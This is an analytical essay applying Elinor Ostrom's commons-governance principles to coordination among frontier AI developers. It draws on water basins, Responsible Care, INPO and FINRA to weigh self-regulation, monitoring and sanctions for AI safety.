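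### How well the principles hold in villages

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) examined 91 studies that evaluated the principles since 1990, some without naming them. Two people scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the lower score counted if they disagreed. The average was 3.73. The 46 detailed case studies averaged 3.85, while nine studies that argued mainly from theory averaged 2.33, so most of the opposition was theoretical.

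The reviewers also coded 77 cases, recording whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term and which principles it followed. They split three of the principles into two parts each. The totals in the table differ because many case descriptions did not cover every principle.

| Principle | Successes that had it | Failures that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Clear membership | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
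| 1b. Clear boundaries of the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2a. Rules that fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2b. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4a. Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
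| 6. Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Outside authorities respect users' right to organize | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successes. Having monitors who answer to the users distinguished successes from failures much better than having monitors alone, although only nine failures provided evidence on this. Participation in rule-making also made a clear difference. The last two principles were present in most of the failures too, and the result for nesting was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

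These figures show association, and causation can run the other way. In one study of 95 Indian forests, the forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had deteriorated. The reviewers worked at Indiana University, as Ostrom did, and she commented on their manuscript. They took some steps to limit bias, such as following each study's conclusions when these differed from their own impressions. They concluded that the principles are well supported but incomplete, and that they make success more likely but do not guarantee it.

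Some of the criticisms that Cox and colleagues collected matter for AI. Singleton and Taylor argued that the successful groups could follow the principles because they were communities of "mutually vulnerable" people. Other researchers found that ties to outside markets weaken cooperation, perhaps because people then depend less on the shared resource. Several critics doubted that the principles work on a larger scale. Cox and colleagues thought some of them plausibly would, including participation and dispute resolution, but had no data on large systems. Young recommended diagnosing the type of problem before choosing institutions to solve it, which for AI means asking what the developers share.

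### What do developers share?

Ostrom divides a common-pool resource into a system that is hard to close to outsiders, such as a fishing ground, and the units people use up, such as tons of fish. Her examples also include bridges, parking garages and mainframe computers, so the definition can cover technology.

The chips and electricity that developers compete for are private goods, because sellers can easily exclude anyone who does not pay. A common-pool resource would have to be something no company can buy for itself. Public trust and a limited margin of safety are two candidates.

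Public trust fits the first half of the definition of a common-pool resource, because if people trust AI products in general, every developer benefits, including the careless ones. But ordinary use does not deplete trust. Each fish a crew lands leaves fewer for other crews, even if the crew obeys every rule, but a developer that serves another million satisfied customers may increase trust. Accidents and misconduct reduce it, though some customers may just move to a rival. A developer can also protect trust by hiding an accident, so a rule that preserved trust could leave people less safe.

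A margin of safety fits better. Ostrom counts the waste that a stream absorbs each year as a resource unit, and one could treat tolerable risk in a similar way. Suppose a society would accept a 1% yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, and each developer adds an independent risk of 0.2%. The combined risk from *n* developers is

1 − (1 − 0.002)ⁿ.

This is just under 1% for five developers and about 1.2% for six. The sixth developer uses up margin the other five were relying on, and they can't easily keep it out of the industry. Chemists can measure how much waste a stream absorbs, but the 1% is a limit somebody chose, and nobody can measure how much of it each developer uses. Cox and colleagues recommend monitoring the resource as well as its users. They cite a comparison of four American oyster fisheries, in which the two that assessed their stocks appeared more sustainable. Nobody can yet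 assess the remaining margin of safety in the same way.

Safety is closer to a public good. If developers prevent a catastrophe, they protect everyone, and protecting one person leaves no less protection for others. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which analyzes AI development as a coordination failure, similarly assumes that building the most advanced systems without adequate safety measures would pose "non-excludable existential risks," which nobody could opt out of.

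Public goods and common-pool resources both tempt people to benefit without contributing, so Ostrom's ideas about contributions, monitoring and penalties remain useful for safety. Her ideas about dividing a limited catch don't apply to safety, because overuse isn't a problem for a pure public good. Her principle of clear membership can even be harmful. A fishery benefits from keeping outsiders off the water, but a safety agreement needs to include everyone who could cause the harm, because a newcomer left out could go on training models without following any shared rule.

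The distinction between operational and collective-choice rules does not depend on the kind of good. Neighbors who share the cost of a streetlight still need a rule on who pays and another on who sets the charge, even though nobody uses up the light.

### Who bears the harm

Villagers who overuse a pasture lose it, so a rule that saves the pasture benefits the people who vote on it. Suppose a rule costs a group *K* and prevents expected harm of *H*, and the group's members would bear a share *s* of that harm. A group that considers only its own interests will adopt the rule if

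*s* × *H* > *K*.

If *K* is 10 and *H* is 100, herders who would bear all the harm will adopt the rule. Developers who would bear only 5% of the harm would have to give up 10 to avoid losing 5, so they would reject the rule, even in an honest, unanimous and well-informed vote. Their staff and owners would also suffer in a catastrophe, and many of them care about other people. But the design principles help a group control its own affairs, and don't by themselves make it consider the interests of outsiders.

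Ostrom restricted her study to cases in which users could seriously harm one another but could not do major harm to outsiders, which excluded asymmetrical pollution problems. Her groups ranged from 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on a renewable resource within one country. We can learn little from them about whether self-government protects people outside the group.

Ostrom's third principle, which gives a say to most people "affected by the operational rules", becomes ambiguous when applied to AI developers. Alanya's fishers both knew the resource and suffered from bad rules, whereas AI developers have most of the knowledge and outsiders bear most of the risk. If "affected" means only the companies bound by a rule, those with the knowledge get a say but most of the possible victims don't. If it means everyone at risk, most of humanity would have to take part, which is impossible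 in a meeting.

Legislators, an agency or public members of a joint body could represent the public in deciding how much risk developers may impose. One public member on a board of seven could not block a decision alone under majority rule, so the board could instead require separate majorities of its developer members and its public members before loosening a threshold. Some critics whom Cox and colleagues cite had a similar worry about villages, where powerful people may control the outcome even when others formally participate.

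Water users near Los Angeles designed their own districts, but officials reviewed the boundaries to make sure that nobody paid the new taxes without benefiting. Ostrom also believed that the court would have refused a settlement that took water rights from some participants and gave them to others. This is a modest precedent, because a wrongly imposed tax does far less harm than an AI catastrophe would, but developers and public authorities could divide the work similarly, with developers drafting the rules and authorities protecting people who had no part in drafting them.

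### Small numbers and unequal stakes

A fisher who agrees to a rule also decides whether to keep it. In a company, an executive signs the agreement, a board may reverse it, and a research team under deadline may have to carry it out, so the company can break a promise its leaders meant to keep. A fine may also hurt stockholders while barely affecting the team that skipped the test. Because it is harder to penalize the right people, Ostrom's principle on sanctions is less dependable for companies. Her operational and collective-choice levels still apply if one specifies which group is making the rule, but a joint rule among six companies also needs a matching internal rule in each of them.

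The small number of frontier developers makes cooperation easier. Six companies form 15 pairs and 100 fishers form 4,950, so the companies have far fewer relationships to manage. Each company also receives a larger share of the benefit from its own effort. If a safety measure costs 5 and produces a benefit of 60 that everyone shares equally, each member of a group of six gets 10 and would gain even by paying for the whole measure alone. In a group of 100, each member gets only 0.6, so anyone who paid for it alone would lose money.

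But Ostrom put group size last in her list of six conditions that make users more likely to adopt better rules when the government neither helps nor hinders them. The list is roughly in order of importance. The table applies it to frontier developers.

| Condition | Do frontier developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Most users agree that they will suffer without a new rule | Partly; three leading developers want joint standards, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has opposed a standards body |
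| The new rule would affect most users in similar ways | Rarely; its effects depend on a company's size, its lead and whether it releases open models |
| Most users value the future of the resource highly | Doubtful while they race |
| Information, change and enforcement cost little | Talks among six companies are cheap, but checking compliance is not |
| Most users trust one another and return favors | Weakly |
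| The group is small and stable | It is small, but newcomers can enter |

Developers do best on the condition that Ostrom ranked lowest. Their unequal positions are a more serious obstacle because companies can agree that they need a rule and still want different versions of it. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another, and both accept that companies should stop for four months at a certain capability threshold. If each stops for four months after reaching the threshold, the leader keeps its six-month lead. If the stop instead ends for everyone four months after the leader reaches the threshold, the follower gets there two months after the stop has ended and never has to wait, so the lead shrinks to two months. Both versions may sound fair, but the leader has good reason to insist on the first and the follower on the second.

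A race also changes how much companies value the future. Ostrom observed that local fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters, care more about future catches than trawler crews who can move on. She added that even users who have held back for years will start to discount the future heavily if others can destroy the resource regardless of their restraint. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its unilateral commitment to pause.

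People with unequal interests can still reach agreement. The Los Angeles water users did so despite different interests, poor information and little willingness to rely on one another's goodwill. Ostrom thought it highly doubtful that they would have succeeded under an indifferent government. Water users in California's Mojave region had the same state institutions and still failed. Rival developers probably need at least as much public help as the Los Angeles users did.

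Ostrom also excluded groups that could form a cartel and influence market prices, so the successful cases she studied can't be used to rebut Cohere's complaint about the largest American labs.

### Secrecy and the condition for compliance

After agreeing to a rule, each user has to decide again and again whether to keep it. Let *C* be what a user gets by complying, *B* what the user gets by breaking the rule, and *S* the sanction. In Ostrom's account, compliance pays if

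*C* > *B* − *S*.

This assumes that punishment is certain. With *q* again as the chance that somebody detects and punishes the breach, the condition becomes

*C* > *B* − *q* × *S*.

The table works through the condition with invented figures. The irrigator's are in dollars and the developer's in millions of dollars.

| Situation | *C* | *B* | *q* | *S* | *B* − *q* × *S* | Does compliance pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
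| Irrigator in a normal year | 1,000 | 1,100 | 0.9 | 200 | 920 | Yes |
| Irrigator in a drought | 400 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 200 | 820 | No |
| Irrigator in a drought who would also lose neighbors' help worth 500 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 700 | 370 | Yes |
| Developer with no close rival | 1,000 | 1,050 | 0.3 | 200 | 990 | Yes |
| Developer with a rival about to release a model | 400 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 200 | 940 | No |

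A race, like a drought, makes breaking the rule much more profitable. The irrigator in a drought needs a sanction of more than $667 to comply, and the neighbors' disapproval can supply most of it. This may partly explain why the fines in Ostrom's long-lived cases were surprisingly low. The developer in a race would need a sanction of more than $2 billion, because the chance of punishment is much lower, at 0.3. If inspectors raised it to 0.9, about $667 million would be enough.

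Monitoring takes irrigators as little effort as it took Alanya's fishers, because the irrigator whose turn is next is already waiting for the water. A rival developer, however, cannot see whether a company has shortened a test. If the breach is discovered months after release, a penalty cannot undo any harm the model has already done.

Secrecy also weakens the willingness to comply. Ostrom borrowed the idea of "quasi-voluntary compliance" from Margaret Levi, who used it to explain why most people pay their taxes. They choose to pay, but only while they believe others are paying too and that the authorities will catch those who don't. A villager who watches the canal on a day when nobody cheats learns that the others are keeping the rules. A developer that tests carefully has no comparable way to learn whether its rivals do.

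Rivalry makes this hard to fix. Village users are well placed to monitor one another, but Anthropic wanted to keep evidence from rival developers when it redacted METR's October assessment. An outside auditor could tell rivals whether a company complied without revealing its methods. What Cox and colleagues found about accountable monitors suggests that the auditor should answer to the whole group, or to the public, rather than to the company it audits.

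The principle of graduated sanctions needs adjusting for AI developers. In a village, a small first fine reminds an otherwise reliable neighbor of the rule without causing resentment, and taking water out of turn once rarely ruins the canal. A mild first penalty would suit a developer that files a report late, but it makes little sense for a first breach that could release a dangerous model.

### How often would the rules have to change?

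AI developers would have far less time than Alanya's fishers to adjust their rules. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) reports that AI time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

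At this rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months, or about 1.8 in three months, 3.2 in six months and 10 in a year. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after its signing, and by then developers' models may handle tasks ten times as long.

Tests go out of date faster than thresholds or approval procedures. If a test's hardest tasks are eight times as long as those current models can complete, models will catch up once the length they can handle has doubled three times, which takes about 11 months. A threshold can last longer, because serious help with building a biological weapon is just as dangerous whichever model provides it. The procedure for approving a new test can last for years. Ostrom's distinction between operational and collective-choice rules is therefore especially useful for AI, since developers can replace the former every few months while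 keeping the latter the same. But a joint body that needs every member's consent for each new test would soon fall behind.

Researchers disagree about how much to rely on the time horizons. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated them using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, so progress through that range was easier than it looked. For longer tasks, which matter more now, the relationship between human time and AI difficulty was close to the one METR assumes.

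METR also treats its estimates of how long people need for each task as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in these estimates and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain. One kind of systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals a little over four months of progress at the current rate. Rule-makers can therefore estimate how often they will need new tests more confidently than they can predict when a model will reach a particular threshold.

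Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Estimates based on METR's measure put the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If Naam is right, rules about everyday research work may need less frequent revision. But safety tests usually resemble benchmarks more than office work, so they would probably still become outdated as quickly as the forecasts imply.

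### Attempts to apply the principles to AI

Researchers have used parts of Ostrom's framework to classify AI institutions, including Gulf governments and open-source software projects. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies all eight of Ostrom's principles to five kinds of resource: data, compute, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. Garrido-Merchán argues that even information can be treated as a commons because, although copying a dataset does not use it up, hosting, documenting and maintaining it takes scarce labor and equipment.

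This works well for the collaborations Garrido-Merchán has in mind, such as data cooperatives and BigScience, whose members built openly licensed language models on publicly funded supercomputers. They have a shared resource and a community that maintains it. Frontier developers fit poorly by the paper's own standard. The paper holds that collective choice most sharply separates a commons from a firm, where the owners set the rules, and from a regulator, where a statute sets them.

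Public tests may be the best candidate for a common-pool resource among rival developers. Anyone can use a public test, and each time somebody posts worked answers online, it becomes less useful for measuring later models, whoever builds them. Developers could sensibly share rules about who may see test questions and who must replace the ones that leak. Those rules would protect the tests, but they would not limit the risk a developer may take after reading the results.

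*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Ostrom's principles inside firms that use AI agents. It treats the principles as "alignment operators", arrangements that change how people and AI agents interact so that they cooperate more and the agents serve the organization's objectives. This could help a developer enforce its own safety rules, but if the developer's main objective is to win a race, better internal cooperation could also help it race faster.

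Harré's own mathematics shows why competition between firms needs separate attention. The paper uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to study natural selection. It divides the change in a population's average trait into an effect of competition between groups and an effect of changes within them. If nothing changes within the groups, it reduces to

*W* × Δ*z* = Cov(*w*, *z*),

where *z* is a group's trait, *w* is its growth factor, *W* is the average growth factor, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when groups with more of the trait grow less.

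Suppose two developers start at the same size. One runs ten safety tests per model and grows by 10%, and the other runs four and grows by 30%. The covariance between tests and growth is −0.3 and the average growth factor is 1.2, so the average number of tests, weighted by size, falls by 0.25, from 7 to 6.75, even though neither developer has weakened its rules. The careful developer could follow all eight of Ostrom's principles internally and the average would still fall, unless a rule that binds both developers stops the other from gaining by testing less.

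## What happened when firms in other industries wrote shared rules

Water companies near Los Angeles, chemical manufacturers, nuclear utilities and stockbrokers each gave somebody the power to make rules that bind the whole group. The water users stopped competing to drain their own supply, but chemical companies that joined their industry's program cut pollution no faster than those that stayed out.

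### Groundwater pumpers near Los Angeles

The Los Angeles groundwater basins are the closest case to an industry in *Governing the Commons*. The users included cities, private water companies, oil companies and other industrial firms, all pumping from layers of sand and gravel that rain refills slowly. According to Ostrom, pumping cost about $134 per acre-foot (enough water to cover an acre one foot deep) in 1985, while imported water cost $240. The basins also store water for periods of high demand, and replacing West Basin's storage alone would have cost about $3 billion. If users pump more than rain replaces, the gravel can compact and hold less water, and seawater can flow in near the coast.

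California law encouraged users to pump too much groundwater. People who owned land above a basin had the first claim to its water, and others could take only the surplus. But anyone who openly took non-surplus water for five years gained a right that outranked the landowners'. Nobody knew how much surplus there was, so a landowner might lose a lawsuit by filing too early or lose the right by waiting too long. Lawyers told their clients to pump as much as they needed and defend it later.

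In the Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped as much as the other 30 producers combined. After failing to negotiate a voluntary cut, it sued the other users in 1937. The court asked a state agency to study the basin. In 1943 the agency reported that users were taking 29,400 acre-feet a year, although the basin could sustain only 21,900.

Before the lawsuit, the users would have gone back to racing one another if negotiations failed. Once it was filed, a judge would decide who had to cut back, and nobody could predict which legal doctrine the judge would follow. Ostrom illustrates their position with round numbers, in acre-feet a year.

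| Outcome | Landowners | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before any cut | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| Judge favors the landowners | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge favors the other users | 4,000 | 18,000 |
| Everyone cuts by the same percentage | 8,800 | 13,200 |

Equal cuts leave each side with more water than its worst result in court. If both sides think the judge will favor the other users with probability *π*, landowners can expect 12,000 − 8,000*π* from a trial. Equal cuts then give landowners more than they expect from a trial only if *π* is above 0.4, and give the other users more only if *π* is below 0.4. The two sides therefore could not both expect more water from settling, but settling spared them an expensive trial and the risk of a ruinous loss. An uncertain threat of regulation could push AI developers toward an agreement for the same reason, if each has a lot to lose.

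Within six months of starting serious talks, 30 of the 32 parties had signed an agreement to cut their pumping by the same percentage, and another signed later. The judge made the agreement binding in December 1944, even on the one company that never signed. That company appealed to the California Supreme Court and lost.

West Basin was harder to settle because the lawsuit there named about 500 parties, none of them dominant, and many inland users thought the seawater was somebody else's problem. By 1952, users were pumping 90,000 acre-feet a year, three times what the basin could sustain. The users' association appointed a committee of six lawyers and five engineers to find a settlement. The engineers concluded that users could cut back by 25% to 30% without serious economic harm. The committee then drafted an interim agreement that would take effect only when the holders of 80% of the water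 rights had signed it and the court had approved it, so nobody had to cut back alone. By November 1954, holders of 82.5% had signed. AI developers could use a similar condition, for instance by agreeing to a testing rule that takes effect only once companies with 80% of frontier computing power have signed.

The West Basin agreement also shows how a joint limit can penalize early restraint. It based each user's share on pumping up to 1949, although the lawsuit began in 1945. The later date made the cuts easier to accept because it raised the total from about 44,000 acre-feet to about 64,000. But it also rewarded users who had pumped more while the case was in court. The California Water Service Company had helped start the lawsuit and then held its own pumping steady, so its share shrank. The company refused to sign but kept to its share. A developer that slows down before a joint limit on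 computing power could also end up with a smaller share if the limit depends on recent use.

The inland city of Hawthorne refused to sign and kept increasing its pumping. By 1960 it was taking 2,250 acre-feet a year more than its share, which lowered the water under its neighbors' wells. The association sent envoys and gave Hawthorne's mayor a seat on its executive committee, but neither persuaded the city. In 1961 the court made the final agreement binding on everyone. Hawthorne appealed, lost and cut its pumping to the limit. If a developer refused to join the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, no court order would bind it to the authority's rules.

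Users in Central Basin watched both cases and settled most of the terms before they went to court.

| | Raymond Basin | West Basin | Central Basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 32 parties | About 500 parties | About 750 well owners |
| Lawsuit and final judgment | 1937–1944 | 1945–1961 | 1962–1965 |
| Cost of reaching agreement | About $300,000 | About $3 million | About $450,000 |
| Change in yearly pumping, in acre-feet | From 29,400 to a limit of 21,900 | From 90,000 to a limit of about 64,000 | An initial cut of 20% |

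In each basin the court appointed a watermaster, a neutral monitor from a state agency. The watermaster checks the meters and publishes every user's total each year. Users pay two-thirds of the cost and can ask the court for a different watermaster. The watermaster reports breaches but leaves lawsuits to the users. When the Moneta Water Company took more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster described its conduct over several pages of an annual report, and the company soon complied. Ostrom found that breaches had been insignificant in the three agreements' combined 107 years.

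The limit in West Basin was still about twice what the basin could sustain. Users there and in Central Basin therefore proposed a public district to tax pumping and buy water to refill both basins, and voters approved it in 1959. Engineers also built a line of wells along the coast that inject fresh water to keep seawater out. The users' agreement gave them time to make these repairs but would not have saved West Basin by itself.

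### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that they have appeared in industries the public considers unsafe or doesn't trust.

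The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to reduce their waste but did not set an amount. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association's board, made up of chemical executives, could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes. One board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the board had expelled nobody for ignoring the codes when King and Lenox tested the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* in 2000.

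King and Lenox could test the program because federal law makes factories report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Responsible Care covered 130 of the companies in 1990 and 160 by 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, using the smallest spill that a company must report, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then rated a plant as dirtier than its peers if its weighted emissions exceeded what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

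They also measured how much each company's total emissions fell from one year to the next:

(*E*₁ − *E*₂) / ½(*E*₁ + *E*₂).

A company that went from 100 to 80, for example, improved by about 22%.

Members started out dirtier than comparable companies. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, so they had more to gain from a better reputation for the industry. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade and improved faster after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before.

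The evidence that the program did no good is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, partly because this test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. The study measured toxic emissions, so it would not have captured any improvement in emergency planning or worker safety.

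King and Lenox suggest that the program protected the companies' shared reputation instead of the air and water that their pollution damaged. A trade association can improve a reputation by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution. Membership can also hide poor performance, because a careless company looks the same as a careful one when both have signed the same codes. AI developers share a reputation too, so a public pledge could similarly protect their reputation and hide carelessness.

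The association later added outside checks. By October 2002, it had replaced the codes with a new management system and introduced a mandatory security program with "third-party verification", according to the industry's reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits King and Lenox's research with helping to improve the program. King also thinks that more successful programs often use third parties to check compliance, and that they rely on pressure from activists or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

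Outside certification addresses the weakness King and Lenox found, since a company can no longer just grade itself. But an auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company has procedures for reducing waste, and a company with good procedures can still pollute heavily. The study's data end in 1996, so they can't show whether certification made members cleaner.

Outsiders also lost their formal place in the program. The association abolished its Public Advisory Panel in 2000 and a short-lived successor in 2006, according to *Environmental Ethics*, an essay by a critic of corporate self-regulation.

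### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 frightened American utilities with nuclear plants, because another serious accident at any one of them could have led the government to close all the plants. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. The title of Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared danger.

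A utility can have a financial reason to pay for inspections of another owner's plant. Suppose an accident at one plant would cost each of 50 other owners $100 million, and inspections would lower the yearly chance of that accident by one percentage point. The inspections would be worth $1 million a year to each of those owners and $50 million a year to all 50 together, not counting any benefit to the plant's own utility or its neighbors.

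Utility executives govern the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which writes standards for running a plant. INPO staff, along with engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant, grade it and report privately to the company's chief executive. A poor grade is embarrassing because the chief executives also learn how their companies compare, and it can be expensive because the utilities' mutual insurer takes the grades into account. The visits make breaches more likely to be detected, and the insurer adds to the sanction.

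The public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can impose a much larger sanction. King and Lenox count two occasions when INPO gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then inspected each plant itself, and in one case ordered a shutdown. Peer pressure without the regulator could be weak. INPO had criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the NRC closed the plant in 1987 because operators had slept on duty. Senior executives left only after the shutdown, when INPO took its criticism to the company's board.

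Rees concluded that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But every American nuclear utility belonged to it, so nobody could compare members with non-members the way King and Lenox did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

INPO also had advantages that AI developers lack. King and Lenox point out that it had few members and that regulation limited competition among them. Many utilities sold power in their own territories at prices that state officials approved, so an engineer could help another company fix its plant without any utility losing customers as a result. An AI developer that explained its best testing methods to a rival might also reveal how it trains its models.

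Confidential reports probably made the utilities more candid with INPO, but people living near a plant could not read them. Those people depended on the NRC to act for them. No American agency has comparable power over AI developers. If a regulator could halt all frontier training after one company's accident, developers would have a similar reason to inspect one another. They would also have a reason to hide one another's accidents, so the regulator would need its own sources of information.

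### FINRA

FINRA, the private regulator of American brokerage firms, oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. It can fine or expel them, and expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. In one routine case this summer, the online broker Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 to settle claims that it had not properly checked the quality of its customers' trades, according to Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance*. A firm can appeal a penalty within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

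FINRA needs the SEC's approval to put a major rule into force. It files a proposal, which the SEC publishes for comment before deciding whether to approve it. The SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" FINRA's existing rules, although Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, writes that it rarely edits them. Stock exchanges and other self-regulatory organizations use the same process. Tierney (2023), in *The stock exchange rulemaking firehose*, examined about 33,000 SEC filings in the government's official journal and found that the SEC had made the vast majority for such organizations. The SEC can hardly give every proposal close attention when there are so many.

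An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute traces how the SEC came to have this much control. Under the 1934 law, the stock exchanges led and the SEC kept its powers in reserve. William O. Douglas, then the SEC's chairman, compared these powers to a loaded shotgun behind the door. Congress later extended the approach to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. Self-regulation left gaps, so in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change the private bodies' rules.

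That did not prevent a serious failure at the NASD, which also ran the Nasdaq stock market. In 1996 the SEC found that the NASD had not properly enforced its rules on Nasdaq, and that the dealers it was supposed to police had undue influence over it. The SEC imposed 14 requirements, including one for substantial public representation in the NASD's governance. In Ostrom's terms, an outside authority changed a constitutional rule, because the trading rules were of little use while dealers had undue influence over their enforcement.

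On November 2, 2026, FINRA asked the SEC to reverse part of that change by letting industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats (Bureaucracy Times, *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules*, 2026). The board currently has 12 public governors, 10 from industry and the chief executive. If everyone votes, the industry governors and the chief executive need at least one public governor to win. On the largest board the proposal allows, 10 industry governors and the chief executive could outvote nine public governors. On the smallest, seven industry governors could win on their own.

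FINRA argues that the main conflict of interest ended when the NASD sold Nasdaq in 2006, that professional staff control enforcement, and that industry governors bring expertise. These points are reasonable, and the audit committee would keep its public majority. But FINRA's members still have an interest in lenient rules, whoever owns Nasdaq. At least FINRA has to persuade the SEC, whereas Anthropic's board can amend the company's safety policy without outside consent.

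In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace...*, former Treasury official Graham Steele (2026) draws on finance to argue that self-regulatory organizations could be one part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. A Washington Examiner article went further, calling for such organizations to be abolished as opaque and unaccountable. A later piece in the same outlet, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), recalls that article but argues that the model may suit AI because the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking.

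Thomas makes the fullest case for letting an industry write its own rules. Thomas argues that industry experts can write rules faster than an agency, and that they have a reason to do it well if the agency will otherwise write the rules itself. Members also want somebody to scrutinize their rivals, and a private body can pay salaries that Congress would never allow for civil servants. Thomas accepts that the industry could capture such a body, and would guard against this with a majority of independent governors, a protection that FINRA is asking to drop.

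Steele and Thomas disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Thomas also wants a public agency that can veto rules and act when the private body does not. The Cato essay raises a problem for both. Under loose supervision, private companies exercise public power with little accountability, while close supervision adds approvals and appeals that remove much of the speed that made self-regulation attractive. FINRA has moved toward close supervision over 90 years, usually after something went wrong, and AI developers may not have that long to learn from their failures.

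Nobody can measure FINRA's results as King and Lenox measured Responsible Care's, because nearly every broker who deals with the public has to belong, which leaves too few non-members for comparison. The number of fines does not help much either, since a rise could mean that FINRA has become stricter or that brokers have become less honest.

### What the comparison can show

| Case | Shared fate | Outside authority | Sanctions | Voice for outsiders | Result |
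|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles basins | Strong, since users drew on the same water | A court, helped by state experts | Publicity and court orders | State officials, and voters on the new district | Users pumped less and rarely broke the limits |
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Partial, through the industry's reputation | No regulator enforced the codes | Expulsion, which the association never used | An advisory panel, until 2000 | Members improved no faster than non-members |
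| INPO | Strong, since one accident could close every plant | The NRC | Poor grades, insurance costs and referral to the NRC | Little, except through the NRC | Rees judged it highly successful, but there were no non-members to compare |
| FINRA | Weaker, since customers can move to another broker | The SEC | Fines and expulsion | A public majority on the board, and comments on rules | No clear measure, and a serious failure at its predecessor |

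Responsible Care was the only one of the four without an outside authority to enforce its rules, and it has the poorest measured result. It also had the weakest sanctions, so the comparison can't show which of the two explains the result. Four features, each present or absent, can combine in 16 ways, and four cases cover at most four of them. The cases are also famous, and researchers chose them partly because something notable happened. They leave out failures such as the Mojave water users, who also sued and created a special district but still took too much water.

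A single case can still disprove a general claim. The Los Angeles basins show that rivals can negotiate a limit that binds even those who refuse to sign, if a court enforces it. Responsible Care shows that companies can join a prominent safety program, meet regularly and adopt the same codes without improving faster than companies outside it. The companies with the most to gain from a better reputation may also be the first to join. Customers and officials should therefore not treat a developer's signature on the Seoul commitments or the White House accord as evidence that it is safer than a company that did not sign.

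The cases are a poor guide to how quickly developers could act. Central Basin's users were the fastest of the three groups, and their first binding limit took effect about ten months after they went to court. They had spent years preparing and had two earlier settlements to copy. At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks AI models can handle would grow about sevenfold in ten months.

Developers would also find it harder than water users or chemical companies to check whether their rules worked. A meter shows how much water a user pumps, and chemical plants had to report their emissions for almost three years before Responsible Care began, whether or not their owners later joined. King and Lenox warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. To test whether a joint standard makes AI developers safer, researchers would need broader incident records than California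 requires, starting before the standard does and including the companies that stay out.
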